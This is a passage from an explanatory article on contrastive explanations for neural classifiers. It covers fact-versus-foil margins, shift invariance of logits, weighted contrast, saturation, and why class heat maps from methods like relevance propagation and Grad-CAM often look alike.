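# Contrastive explanations of neural classifiers: finding the features that separate one class from another

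## What it means to ask why one class rather than another

A contrastive explanation gives the reason a classifier chose one class rather than a specific alternative. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, and assigns it to one class from a fixed list. The class whose choice needs explaining is the *fact* (usually the model's own prediction), and the specific alternative is the *foil*. Most methods for explaining neural networks leave out the foil and report which parts of the input raised the score of the predicted class. Contrastive methods look for the features that separate the fact from the foil, which can differ from the features that raised the predicted class's score.

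*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a model that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. Suppose the biography mentions medical school, patients and a practice that specialises in dental implants, and the model predicts "dentist". Someone might ask why it chose "dentist" with no alternative in mind, or why it chose "dentist" rather than a particular alternative, called the foil. If the foil is "accountant", nearly all of these details help explain the choice, since accountants don't have patients. If the foil is "surgeon", only the dental implants do, because a surgeon's biography would also mention medical school and patients.

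Something similar happens when people give the explanations. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the words that justified a person's occupation in 100 biographies, once with no foil and once with another medical occupation as the foil. One biography described a surgeon with a medical degree whose training focused on facial plastic surgery and head and neck surgery, "otherwise known as Otolaryngology". The annotators marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" when there was no foil, but marked neither when there was one.

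### Scores, margins and attributions

In its last step, a neural classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to one. If the biography model had only three classes, with made-up logits of 5 for dentist, 4 for surgeon and 0 for accountant, softmax would give probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005.

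A contrastive question is about the *margin*, which is the logit of the fact minus the logit of the foil. In the example, the margin is 1 when the foil is "surgeon" and 5 when the foil is "accountant". The *pairwise probability* is the fact's probability divided by the sum of the fact's and the foil's probabilities. It equals 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, which gives 0.73 against "surgeon" and 0.99 against "accountant". Neither quantity depends on the logits of other classes. Adding a fourth occupation with an enormous logit would shrink all three original probabilities to almost nothing, but the margins and pairwise probabilities would stay the same as long as the original logits did.

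An *attribution* is a score for how much a feature of the input contributed to a chosen output quantity. One common way to compute attributions uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes slightly. A language model represents each word as a long vector of numbers, so each word has a vector of gradients. The length of that vector, called the gradient norm, measures how sensitive the output is to the word, but not whether the word raises or lowers it. Multiplying each gradient by the matching number in the word's vector and adding the products gives a signed score, which can count for or against the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a related but more elaborate method, starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the words.

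All of these methods require first choosing the output quantity. Eberle and colleagues chose the logit of the predicted class for their ordinary explanations, and the margin, the difference between that logit and the foil's, for their contrastive ones. The rest of the procedure is the same for both.

The other common approach is the *removal test*, which deletes or masks a word, or blurs a patch of an image, then runs the model again to see how the output changes. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change rather than complete removal, so the two methods can disagree about the same word in a network with strongly curved responses. The experimenter must also choose which output to measure. Deleting "medical school" and measuring the change in the dentist logit is a different test from measuring the change in its margin over "surgeon".

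The feature can be a word or a patch, but it can also be a *concept*, a human-readable property such as the gender of the person in the biography. Researchers represent a concept as a direction, or a set of directions, in the network's internal numbers. Concepts matter in a second task that Jacovi and colleagues use, natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the two conflict, and *neutral* if the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. Take the premise "A woman is playing a violin on stage" and the hypothesis "A woman is making music". The right label is entailment. It is entailment rather than contradiction because nothing in the sentences conflicts. That doesn't explain why it is entailment rather than neutral, since nothing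 conflicts in a neutral pair either. The label isn't neutral because playing a violin is a way of making music.

With only two classes, there is only one possible foil, and contrastive and ordinary explanations are nearly the same in practice. Eberle and colleagues compared the words that relevance propagation picked out with and without a foil in film reviews that were either positive or negative. The agreement was 0.99 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suggest that in a two-class task the method already contrasts each class with the other. Differences between contrastive and ordinary explanations are probably easier to see in tasks with three or more classes.

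### Facts and foils in the philosophy of explanation

Philosophers worked on this problem well before anyone applied it to neural networks. Peter Lipton's paper *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that explaining something means giving its causes. But any event has many causes, and most of them make poor explanations. Lipton proposes choosing among them using the Difference Condition, under which an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening.

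In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a race that Johnson won at high altitude. If Johnson runs unusually well at altitude and Christie doesn't, the altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie. If Williams is also an altitude specialist, the altitude doesn't explain why Johnson won rather than Williams, even though it was still a cause of Johnson's victory.

Lipton was partly arguing against David Lewis. On Lewis's account, the explanation must cite something that caused the fact but would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened instead. Lewis's example was his visit to Monash University in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. His wish to be among good friends doesn't explain the choice, since he had good friends at Oxford too. Lipton objected that Oxford might also have invited him. In that case the Monash invitation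 would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

The disagreement carries over to classifiers. A biography might contain one phrase that strongly favours "dentist", another that favours "surgeon" just as strongly, and a third detail that decides between them. A method that scores each phrase by its effect on the margin will still give the dentist phrase a high score, in line with Lewis's account. On Lipton's account, the dentist phrase explains nothing by itself, because the surgeon phrase is its counterpart. The usual working definition of a *distinguishing feature*, a feature that changes the margin between fact and foil, is closer to Lewis's account than to Lipton's. That seems tolerable as long as the explanation also shows the features that favoured the foil, since listing only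 the positive scores would mislead in the case Lipton described.

Lipton admits another problem with the Difference Condition. It is easy to apply when there are two real cases to compare, such as one patient with a disease and one without, but it is much less clear how to apply it to a single case. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer for which that rise in temperature was missing. A classifier that has processed one biography also gives us only a single case.

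In *Contrastive explanation*, Miller (2021) distinguishes two types of contrastive question. In the first, the foil is hypothetical, as in "Why did the model output 'bee' for this image rather than 'fly'?" In the second, both outcomes happened, but in different situations, as in "Why did the model output 'bee' for this image when it output 'fly' for that one?" Miller calls the second outcome a *surrogate* to distinguish it from a hypothetical foil. Questions with a surrogate also arise when an updated model gives a different output for an old input. Contrastive methods for neural classifiers mostly address the first type.

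When someone asks why a model output one class (the fact) rather than another (the foil), there is no second actual case to compare, so Miller uses a hypothetical one inside the model. The answer consists of pairs of values, each matching a value of the input that helped cause the fact with a different value that would have helped cause the foil. Miller's toy classifier sorts arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stinger. For "bee rather than fly", the pairs are a stinger instead of no stinger, and four wings instead of two. Having six legs is a cause of the output "bee", because the model would not have output "bee" without them, but flies also have six legs, so the legs are not part of the answer. Someone who knew only the number of wings could give a satisfactory answer without knowing everything that makes the model output "bee".

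These ideas reached AI research mainly through a survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its best-known finding is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually have in mind something else that they expected, called the foil, even if they don't mention it. For example, being hot explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either. Miller also points out that two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil, don't amount to a contrastive explanation, because the listener still has to find the difference between them.

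The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, cited in the survey, disagree and hold that some why-questions have no hidden foil. In their view, people ask such questions because they are curious about how a fact fits into the world, and ask contrastive ones when something has surprised them.

Later experiments with text tasks gave mixed results. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) had ten annotators answer 100 commonsense questions and explain their answers, without telling them what an explanation should look like. The annotators explicitly contrasted the right answer with the wrong one in 76% of the examples from one dataset and 64% from the other. But every question supplied a foil by listing two candidate answers, so the results provide little evidence about how people explain an answer when nobody has named an alternative.

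Eberle and colleagues tested the claim more directly. Their annotators marked an average of four words when they had a foil and eight when they did not, which fits the idea that a foil narrows an explanation. But agreement between the two groups was about as high as agreement within each group, so changing the question altered the choice of words no more than changing the annotator did. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default.

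The biographies may be part of the reason. All the dentists' biographies contained specialised words such as "dental", and the annotators marked them every time. Such a word distinguishes a dentist from any foil, so it works as an answer to both questions. The annotators were also justifying a label they had been given, which the study distinguishes from how people reach a decision. All this weakens the argument that contrastive explanations must be better because they are how people naturally explain, but it doesn't undermine the contrastive question as a question about models.

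### Contrastive questions, counterfactual edits and contrastive learning

The word "counterfactual" causes much confusion here because a foil, an outcome that didn't happen, is itself a kind of counterfactual. Miller distinguishes foils from the counterfactuals people use to test for causes, where they imagine the cause absent and ask whether the outcome would still have followed. For example, "surgeon" is a foil, while the same biography without the words "dental implants" is a counterfactual input.

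A *counterfactual edit* is a change to the input that changes the model's decision. Replacing "dental implants" with "heart transplants" might change the model's answer from "dentist" to "surgeon", and a reader could compare the two versions to learn something about why the model preferred one to the other. Paranjape and colleagues describe counterfactuals as one way to answer a contrastive question. Their own explanations leave the input unchanged and contrast the two answers in words. For example, peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet, so someone who wants a sweet snack eats the raisins.

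Nor does every edit answer the question. Unless the search for an edit has a target class, it can stop at whichever class is easiest to reach, and that may not be the foil that the questioner cares about. Even an edit that does reach the foil may work by adding new evidence for "surgeon", which reveals little about what in the original text favoured "dentist". Miller complains that most methods for answering "why not?" questions in AI are counterfactual without being contrastive, because they make no explicit use of the difference between fact and foil. (Confusingly, Miller also uses the name "counterfactual questions" for questions with a hypothetical foil.)

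*Contrastive learning* is a way of training a network, not of explaining one. It pulls the network's internal representations of matching examples together and pushes those of non-matching examples apart. A network trained this way still needs explaining, and the explanation may or may not be contrastive.

### One class's score and the gap between two classes

Changing the score of one class is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to separate that class from a given foil. It isn't sufficient because the feature may be *shared evidence*, meaning that it moves the logits of fact and foil in the same direction by similar amounts. For example, a mention of medical school may raise the dentist and surgeon logits by the same large amount. Deleting it would then lower the dentist logit sharply but leave the margin between the two unchanged. It isn't necessary because a feature can act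 on the foil alone. A remark that someone refers all operations to a colleague might lower the surgeon logit without affecting the dentist logit. An experimenter who watched only the dentist logit would see no effect, although that remark could be what put "dentist" ahead.

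## Why an effect on one class score does not show that a feature separates two classes

A single class's score can be misleading. For example, suppose a model for natural language inference gives entailment a logit of 4, contradiction 1.5 and neutral 0, so it predicts entailment with a probability of 0.909. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each logit is a sum of contributions from features of the premise and hypothesis.

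Feature A is word overlap, meaning that all the important words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. Sentences that share their words usually agree or conflict, so overlap raises the entailment and contradiction logits and lowers the neutral logit. Feature B is a vague word in the hypothesis, such as "somewhere", which makes the hypothesis harder to contradict. The numbers are made up.

| | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
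|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Feature B | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Everything else | +2 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Logit | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

Removing feature A (word overlap) lowers the entailment logit from 4 to 2. Entailment's margin over neutral falls from 4 to 1, but its margin over contradiction stays at 2.5 because the contradiction logit also falls by 2. Word overlap is therefore strong evidence for entailment over neutral but not over contradiction, a difference that an experimenter who measured only the entailment logit would miss.

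Removing feature B leaves the entailment logit at 4, so an experimenter who measured only that logit would see no effect. But the removal also raises the contradiction logit from 1.5 to 3.5, which cuts entailment's lead over contradiction by four-fifths, from 2.5 to 0.5.

The probability of entailment falls from 0.909 to 0.690 without feature A, and to 0.615 without feature B. These drops show that both features affect entailment, but you need the probabilities of neutral and contradiction to see which foil gained in each case. Without feature A, neutral rises from 0.017 to 0.254 and contradiction falls from 0.075 to 0.057. Without feature B, contradiction rises to 0.373 and neutral falls to 0.011.

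Jacovi and colleagues found a real counterpart of feature A in word overlap. They erased it from the internal representation of RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further on this task. The pairwise probability of entailment fell by 0.433 when the foil was neutral, but by only 0.006 when it was contradiction. For feature A in the made-up example, the falls would be 0.25 and 0.

### Shared, one-sided and opposed evidence

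A feature's contribution to the margin is its contribution to the fact's logit minus its contribution to the foil's. There are three main ways for the two contributions to combine:

- Shared evidence moves both logits together, as feature A does for entailment and contradiction, and barely affects the margin.
- One-sided evidence moves only one of the two logits, as feature B does for entailment and contradiction.
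- Opposed evidence moves the two logits in opposite directions, as feature A does for entailment and neutral. The effects add up, so a contribution of 2 to one logit and −1 to the other changes the margin by 3.

A test that measures only the fact's logit overstates shared evidence, understates opposed evidence, and misses one-sided evidence that acts on the foil. It is accurate only for one-sided evidence that acts on the fact. Many real features will fall between these types. A feature that adds 2 to the fact's logit and 1.5 to the foil's is mostly shared, but it still separates the classes by 0.5. A feature's type also depends on the foil, which is why feature A appears in the list twice.

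Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated images that maximised a class's raw score, to show what a network had learned about that class. They avoided the probability because an image can reach a high probability by lowering the scores of other classes, which doesn't help show what a typical dalmatian looks like. But if the question is why the model chose "dalmatian" rather than "leopard", whatever lowers the leopard score is part of the answer.

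### Adding the same amount to every logit

The classifier's behaviour doesn't determine its individual logits. Adding the same amount t to every logit multiplies each exponential in softmax by e^t. This factor cancels between the numerator and denominator, so no probability changes. The margins stay the same too, because t cancels in the subtraction. This property, called *shift invariance*, holds even if t varies from one input to the next, provided it is the same for every class.

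*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives an example with a linear model, where a feature's attribution for a class is the feature's value times its weight for that class. Adding the same amount to the feature's weight for every class changes its attributions but not the model's predictions.

In the worked example, subtracting 2 from each of feature A's contributions and adding 5 to each of feature B's changes them to 0, 0 and −3 for A and +5, +3 and +5 for B. The logits become 7, 4.5 and 3. The probability of entailment is still 0.909, and the modified model classifies every other input as before. But in an explanation of the entailment logit, feature A's score falls from 2 to 0 and feature B's rises from 0 to 5, even though their contributions to the margins haven't changed.

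The rewriting also changes which type of evidence each feature provides. Feature A no longer moves the logits of entailment and contradiction, and feature B, which used to be one-sided, now raises both by unequal amounts. The three types therefore describe how a particular network arrives at its scores. They help predict the result of a test on one logit, but only the difference between a feature's two contributions reflects the classifier's behaviour.

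Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make this argument for neural networks in general in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the input to every logit adds that function's gradient to each logit's gradient, but doesn't change the model's probabilities or training loss. A logit's gradient can therefore be given any pattern without affecting either. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless.

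Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit. They then ran Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients of a class's score to combine a network's internal feature maps into a heat map. The heat maps for "soccer ball" and "maze" both highlighted the upper left corner of the photograph. The change to the logits did not affect the model's output probabilities or the heat maps computed from them.

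Nobody adds such a term to an ordinary network, but training wouldn't remove it. The usual loss depends only on the probabilities, so its gradient with respect to t is zero, as Lerma and Lucas point out. In another paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), they warn that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs near a given input but very different logit gradients. The two networks' gradients might then rank the same two features in opposite orders.

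It is therefore puzzling that the logit gradients of ordinary networks often pick out sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also roughly measures how typical the image is of its class, and they treat it as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density. They tested this by training versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training objective that brought this implicit density closer to the real distribution of images, and another had one that pushed it further away.

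They then replaced the pixels that each version's gradients ranked as least relevant, and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. The first version's gradients were better at identifying irrelevant pixels than the ordinary network's, and the second version's were worse. The order was the same when they used every set of gradients to explain the ordinary network.

The gradient of a class's logit may show what would make an image more typical of that class, but those features need not separate the class from others. Whiskers, for example, make a photograph more typical of both a tabby cat and a Persian cat.

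Using margins removes this source of arbitrariness but not all others. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient greatly while hardly changing the loss itself. A ripple added to a margin would have the same effect. Removal tests are less affected, because a ripple of small height can only slightly change the difference between two measurements.

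*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proved that an input with the same weight for every class contributes nothing to the softmax output. It proposed removing the arbitrary shift by subtracting the average weight over all classes before computing attributions. In the worked example, feature A's contributions become +1, +1 and −2, and feature B's become about +0.67, −1.33 and +0.67, whatever the original shift. But these scores are relative to the average over all classes, not to a foil, so feature A still has a positive score for entailment although it does nothing to separate entailment from contradiction.

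### What an explanation of the probability compares

Since probabilities aren't affected by a shared shift, explaining the probability might seem enough. For the pairwise probability it nearly is. Write y_f and y_g for the logits of fact and foil, and p_f and p_g for their probabilities. Softmax divides e^(y_f) and e^(y_g) by the same total, which cancels:

p_f / (p_f + p_g) = e^(y_f) / (e^(y_f) + e^(y_g)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(y_f − y_g)))

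The last step divides the top and bottom by e^(y_f). The result is the *sigmoid* of the margin, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so the pairwise probability changes only when the margin changes.

The ordinary probability of a class involves all its rivals. For a class t, its logarithm is:

log p_t = y_t − log Σ_k e^(y_k)

where the sum runs over every class k, including t. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input. Differentiating the last term gives an average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the probabilities of their classes:

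∇ log p_t = ∇y_t − Σ_k p_k ∇y_k

Taking class t out of the sum leaves (1 − p_t)∇y_t, minus a sum over the rivals s. Dividing by 1 − p_t inside the bracket and multiplying by it outside gives:

∇ log p_t = (1 − p_t) × [∇y_t − Σ_(s≠t) (p_s / (1 − p_t)) ∇y_s]

The weights p_s / (1 − p_t) add up to 1, because the rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_t. The bracket therefore compares class t with a weighted average of its rivals, in which more probable rivals get more weight. The gradient of p_t itself is the same expression multiplied by p_t.

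Wang and Wang call the quantity in the bracket *weighted contrast*, and show that for several gradient-based methods it is proportional to an explanation of the probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives an equivalent formula for Grad-CAM. Before any step that discards negative values, the heat map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heat map and each rival's.

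Wang and Wang compare it with two older ways of bringing in the rivals. If φ_t is a feature's attribution for the logit of class t, and there are n classes, the three formulas are:

- Mean contrast: φ_t − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_(s≠t) φ_s, which gives all rivals equal weight.
- Max contrast: φ_t − φ_r, where r is the rival with the highest logit.
- Weighted contrast: φ_t − Σ_(s≠t) α_s φ_s, where α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t).

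In the worked example, contradiction has a weight of 0.82 among the rivals of entailment and neutral has 0.18. The measures give the two features these scores:

| Quantity explained | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment logit | 2 | 0 |
| Margin over contradiction (also max contrast) | 0 | 2 |
| Margin over neutral | 3 | 0 |
| Mean contrast | 1.5 | 1 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.55 | 1.64 |

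Feature A's weighted contrast of 0.55 averages its effects against contradiction (0) and neutral (3). A reader who saw only the 0.55 could not tell feature A from one that gave entailment a small advantage over both other classes.

The average also shifts when other features change. Without feature B, contradiction becomes a much stronger rival and its weight rises to 0.97. The weighted contrast of feature A then falls from 0.55 to about 0.09, although feature A's contributions to the three logits stay the same.

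Mean contrast avoids that instability, but it includes rivals that were never plausible. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) describes a small network where equal penalties for two rivals cancel a feature's relevance and give the credit to the wrong input. Max contrast uses a single foil, but selects it by the model's scores, so it can explain the contrast with contradiction even if the person asking had neutral in mind.

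Weighted contrast is still useful for explaining why the model chose this class rather than any other. The bracket in the formula is exactly the gradient of log(p_t / (1 − p_t)), the log-odds of the class against all its rivals combined. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, expresses these log-odds as a "soft minimum" of the margins over all the rivals, a smooth version of the smallest margin. For margins of 2.5 and 4, it is about 2.3. In the review's example, evidence for "locomotive" in an image lowers the probability of "passenger car". That evidence affects the log-odds of "passenger car" but need not affect its raw score.

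Researchers often leave unclear whether they are explaining a logit or a probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods based on class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, tended to perform better on probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better on logits. Wang and Wang note that classifiers written with the PyTorch library usually leave out the final softmax, so explanation tools often explain a logit even when the method's inventors meant the probability. The choice also mattered in image tests that Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025). Small changes guided by weighted contrast raised the target's probability, while changes guided by its logit gradient mainly raised the logit.

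### Why two classes are a special case

With two classes, each class has only one rival, so mean, max and weighted contrast all reduce to the margin, and the pairwise probability is the ordinary probability. Many two-class models have only one output score, which they pass through a sigmoid. That score is already a margin, because the other class's logit is in effect fixed at zero. Wang and Wang prove that training such a model by gradient descent is equivalent to training one with two outputs and taking the difference between those outputs.

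In a two-output model, a feature that affects one logit does not necessarily affect the margin, since it could add 2 to both logits. In practice, training makes this unlikely. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the other. With two classes, these gradients are equal and opposite, so each training step changes the two sets of final weights by equal and opposite amounts. If the weights start near zero, one logit ends up close to the negative of the other, and each is about half the margin in size.

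This probably helps explain why Eberle and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between explanations with and without a foil for film reviews. With three or more classes, the gradients still sum to zero across all classes, but any two classes can share evidence that counts against a third, as entailment and contradiction do in the example.

### Swapping the fact and foil, and combining foils

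Some attribution methods are *linear*, meaning that the attribution for a sum or difference of two outputs is the sum or difference of their attributions. Gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and the *Shapley value* all have this property. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding a feature over every possible order of adding the features, and Cai lists linearity among the four axioms that define it.

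For a linear attribution method, a feature's attribution for the margin is its attribution for the fact's score minus its attribution for the foil's score. Swapping the fact and foil therefore reverses the sign of every attribution. If feature B contributes 2 to entailment's lead over contradiction, it contributes −2 when the two classes are swapped.

Attributions also add up across foils. Feature A contributes 0 to entailment's lead over contradiction and 3 to contradiction's lead over neutral, so it contributes 3 to entailment's lead over neutral. Feature B contributes 2 and −2 to the same two leads, so it contributes 0 to entailment's lead over neutral. One attribution per class is therefore enough to compare any two classes. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, 1,000 attributions cover all 499,500 pairs.

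Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, tried to turn images of a handwritten 8 into a 3 or a 6 by erasing pixels. They subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for the 8 and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences. They judged each explanation method by the change in the log-odds between the two digits, which is the change in the margin.

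Common processing steps break these rules. The gradient norm is the same for a margin and its negative, so it gives identical explanations for "why entailment rather than contradiction?" and "why contradiction rather than entailment?" Standard Grad-CAM discards negative values at the end, so its map shows the evidence for the fact but not the evidence for the foil. Rescaling each heat map to a common range before subtracting one from the other also breaks additivity, because each map then has its own units.

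Swapping the fact and foil reverses the sign of a change in pairwise probability, but the changes don't add up across foils. Removing feature A leaves the pairwise probability of entailment against contradiction unchanged and lowers the pairwise probability of contradiction against neutral by 0.64. It lowers the pairwise probability of entailment against neutral by only 0.25, rather than the 0.64 that adding the first two changes would give.

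### How confident predictions hide effects

The pairwise probability can also make an important feature look unimportant when the margin is large, because the sigmoid flattens out there. If removing a feature halves the margin from 8 to 4, the pairwise probability falls by less than 0.02, from 0.9997 to 0.982. If removing another feature lowers the margin by the same amount, from 2 to −2, the pairwise probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12.

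This flattening, called *saturation*, also affects gradients. For a two-class model, *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019) gives the gradient of a class's probability p as p(1 − p) times the difference between the two logits' gradients. p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two classes are equally probable, but about 0.0003 when their logits differ by 8. Cai describes a photograph that an image classifier labelled "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10^(−15). The heat map based on the probability failed to highlight the animal.

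Cai's remedy is to explain the sum of the logit and the log-probability. When the model is very confident, the second term almost vanishes, so the heat map is nearly the same as the one for the raw logit. This restores the signal but also brings back the evidence shared with other classes. The log-odds avoid both problems because their gradient is the weighted contrast without the shrinking factor. When the foil is named, the margin avoids them more directly.

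Saturation can also reduce a feature's credit when another feature raises the same logit. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 paper, a feature that adds 100 to a logit gets a credit of 0.5 for raising the sigmoid's output from 0.5 to 1. If a second feature also adds 100, each gets 0.25, although each still adds 100 to the logit.

Jacovi and colleagues' result for word overlap therefore has two possible explanations. Removing overlap lowered the pairwise probability against contradiction by 0.006, and a fall that small is what we would expect if overlap were evidence for both classes. But the fall would also be small if overlap had supplied a good part of a very large margin and the margin stayed large without it. Comparing the margins before and after the removal would distinguish the two explanations.

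The margin and the pairwise probability are useful for different purposes. The margin shows how much of one class's lead a feature supplies, while the pairwise probability shows whether losing the feature would bring the model close to scoring the other class higher. Averaged over many inputs, the change in pairwise probability mostly reflects close decisions, whereas the change in the margin also includes large shifts in decisions where one class stays well ahead. Reporting both would avoid most misreadings.

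### What the algebra leaves open

The example assumed that each feature had a definite contribution, and therefore that there was only one way to remove it. In a real network, something has to take the feature's place. Wang and Wang note that image networks need an input of a fixed size, so a patch can't simply be left out. In different versions of their tests, they blurred the patches, replaced them with zeros, or replaced them with the image's average colour.

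The same choice can arise with methods that never delete anything. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two digit classifiers with identical outputs in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. One received images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other the same images with values from −1 to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave different attributions for the two, because zero meant black in one and white in the other. The difference disappeared when they used a method called integrated gradients and measured each pixel against black in both classifiers.

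Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje advise choosing a reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. A contrastive explanation thus involves two comparisons, one between classes and one between the actual input and a substitute. Naming the foil determines which classes are compared, but the substitute must still be chosen.

Features also interact, so the table of fixed contributions at the start of this section is a simplification. Suppose two phrases in a biography are each enough to bring the margin to its maximum. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so testing one phrase at a time would suggest that neither matters, but removing both could eliminate the margin. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje describe a small network that behaves this way, and its gradient is also zero for both inputs.

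In another of their examples, the output is the smaller of two inputs. Gradient methods give all the credit to the smaller input, although the output would be zero without the other. One of their own rules splits the credit equally. This seems reasonable, but it is a convention for dividing a joint effect, and explaining the margin instead of a logit still requires such a convention.

Finally, the formulas apply to any feature, whether or not it means anything to a person. It could be word overlap, a single pixel or an arbitrary direction in a network's internal numbers. An attribution could therefore measure a feature's effect on the margin correctly without the reader being able to say what the feature is. Wang and Wang warn that people tend to trust a heat map that traces the object neatly, even though the model may have relied on something else, such as a person in the corner of a photograph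 of a bird.

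## Heat maps that compare two classes in images

Ordinary heat maps often look similar whichever class they explain. Gu, Yang and Tresp found this in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) with photographs containing both zebras and elephants. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the scores that VGG16, a standard image classifier, gave to "zebra" and "African elephant". The two maps were the same, and each highlighted both animals.

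They also tested three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they drew maps for the network's top three predictions and for ten classes picked at random from its top 100. The maps were almost identical, so nobody could tell from a map which class it explained, let alone what separated that class from another.

Heat maps for two classes can look alike because the method loses information about the class as it works back through the network, or because the scores for both classes depend on the same parts of the image.

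### Maps that lose track of the class

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied methods that replace the ordinary gradient with their own rules for passing relevance backwards. Many of these methods pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a non-negative matrix. Over many layers, the result depends less and less on where the relevance started.

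For example, suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, it is split 58 to 42 after three layers. If it all starts at the second unit, it is split 56 to 44. After more layers, both splits approach 57 to 43. In a classifier, the class determines where the relevance starts, so the maps for all classes approach the same pattern.

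Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens under fairly general conditions and then measured it in real networks. They compared the map for each photograph's correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity index where 1 means identical. The pairs of maps scored very close to 1 for the methods that erase the starting point, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

Sixt and colleagues also used a check, proposed by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The final choice between classes depends on the last layer, so a map that stays the same when that layer is randomized can't faithfully explain the choice. Adebayo and colleagues had reported this failure only for guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. Sixt and colleagues found that several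 forms of relevance propagation and most related methods failed too. DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje in 2017, passed because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other.

Gu and colleagues instead attributed the identical maps to the pattern of active units in the network, which is the same whichever class the backward pass starts from. Sixt and colleagues reject this, and their account seems more convincing, since the ordinary gradient passes through the same active units and still depends on the class. A later paper, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), is less critical of these methods, arguing that their maps show what information the network used rather than giving each input a score.

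This fault went unnoticed for a long time, partly because most test photographs contain one object. A map that highlights the only animal in a picture looks right whichever animal class it is meant to explain.

### Classes that share their evidence

Grad-CAM doesn't have this fault, but its maps for similar classes can still look alike. In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a network that labelled an image of a screwdriver "screwdriver" with probability 0.49 and "syringe" with probability 0.38. The Grad-CAM maps for the two labels were almost identical.

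In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain how this happens. At the last layer before the logits, Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight proportional to the one the classifier uses to compute the class's logit. Similar classes have similar weights, so they get similar heat maps. For example, the blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. Grad-CAM highlights the blue body for both because that feature raises both logits.

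In this case the ordinary map may accurately explain one logit, but it doesn't show what separates that class from another. This can be fixed by changing the quantity that the map explains, whereas a method that loses information about the class needs different rules for its backward pass.

### Subtracting a map for everything else

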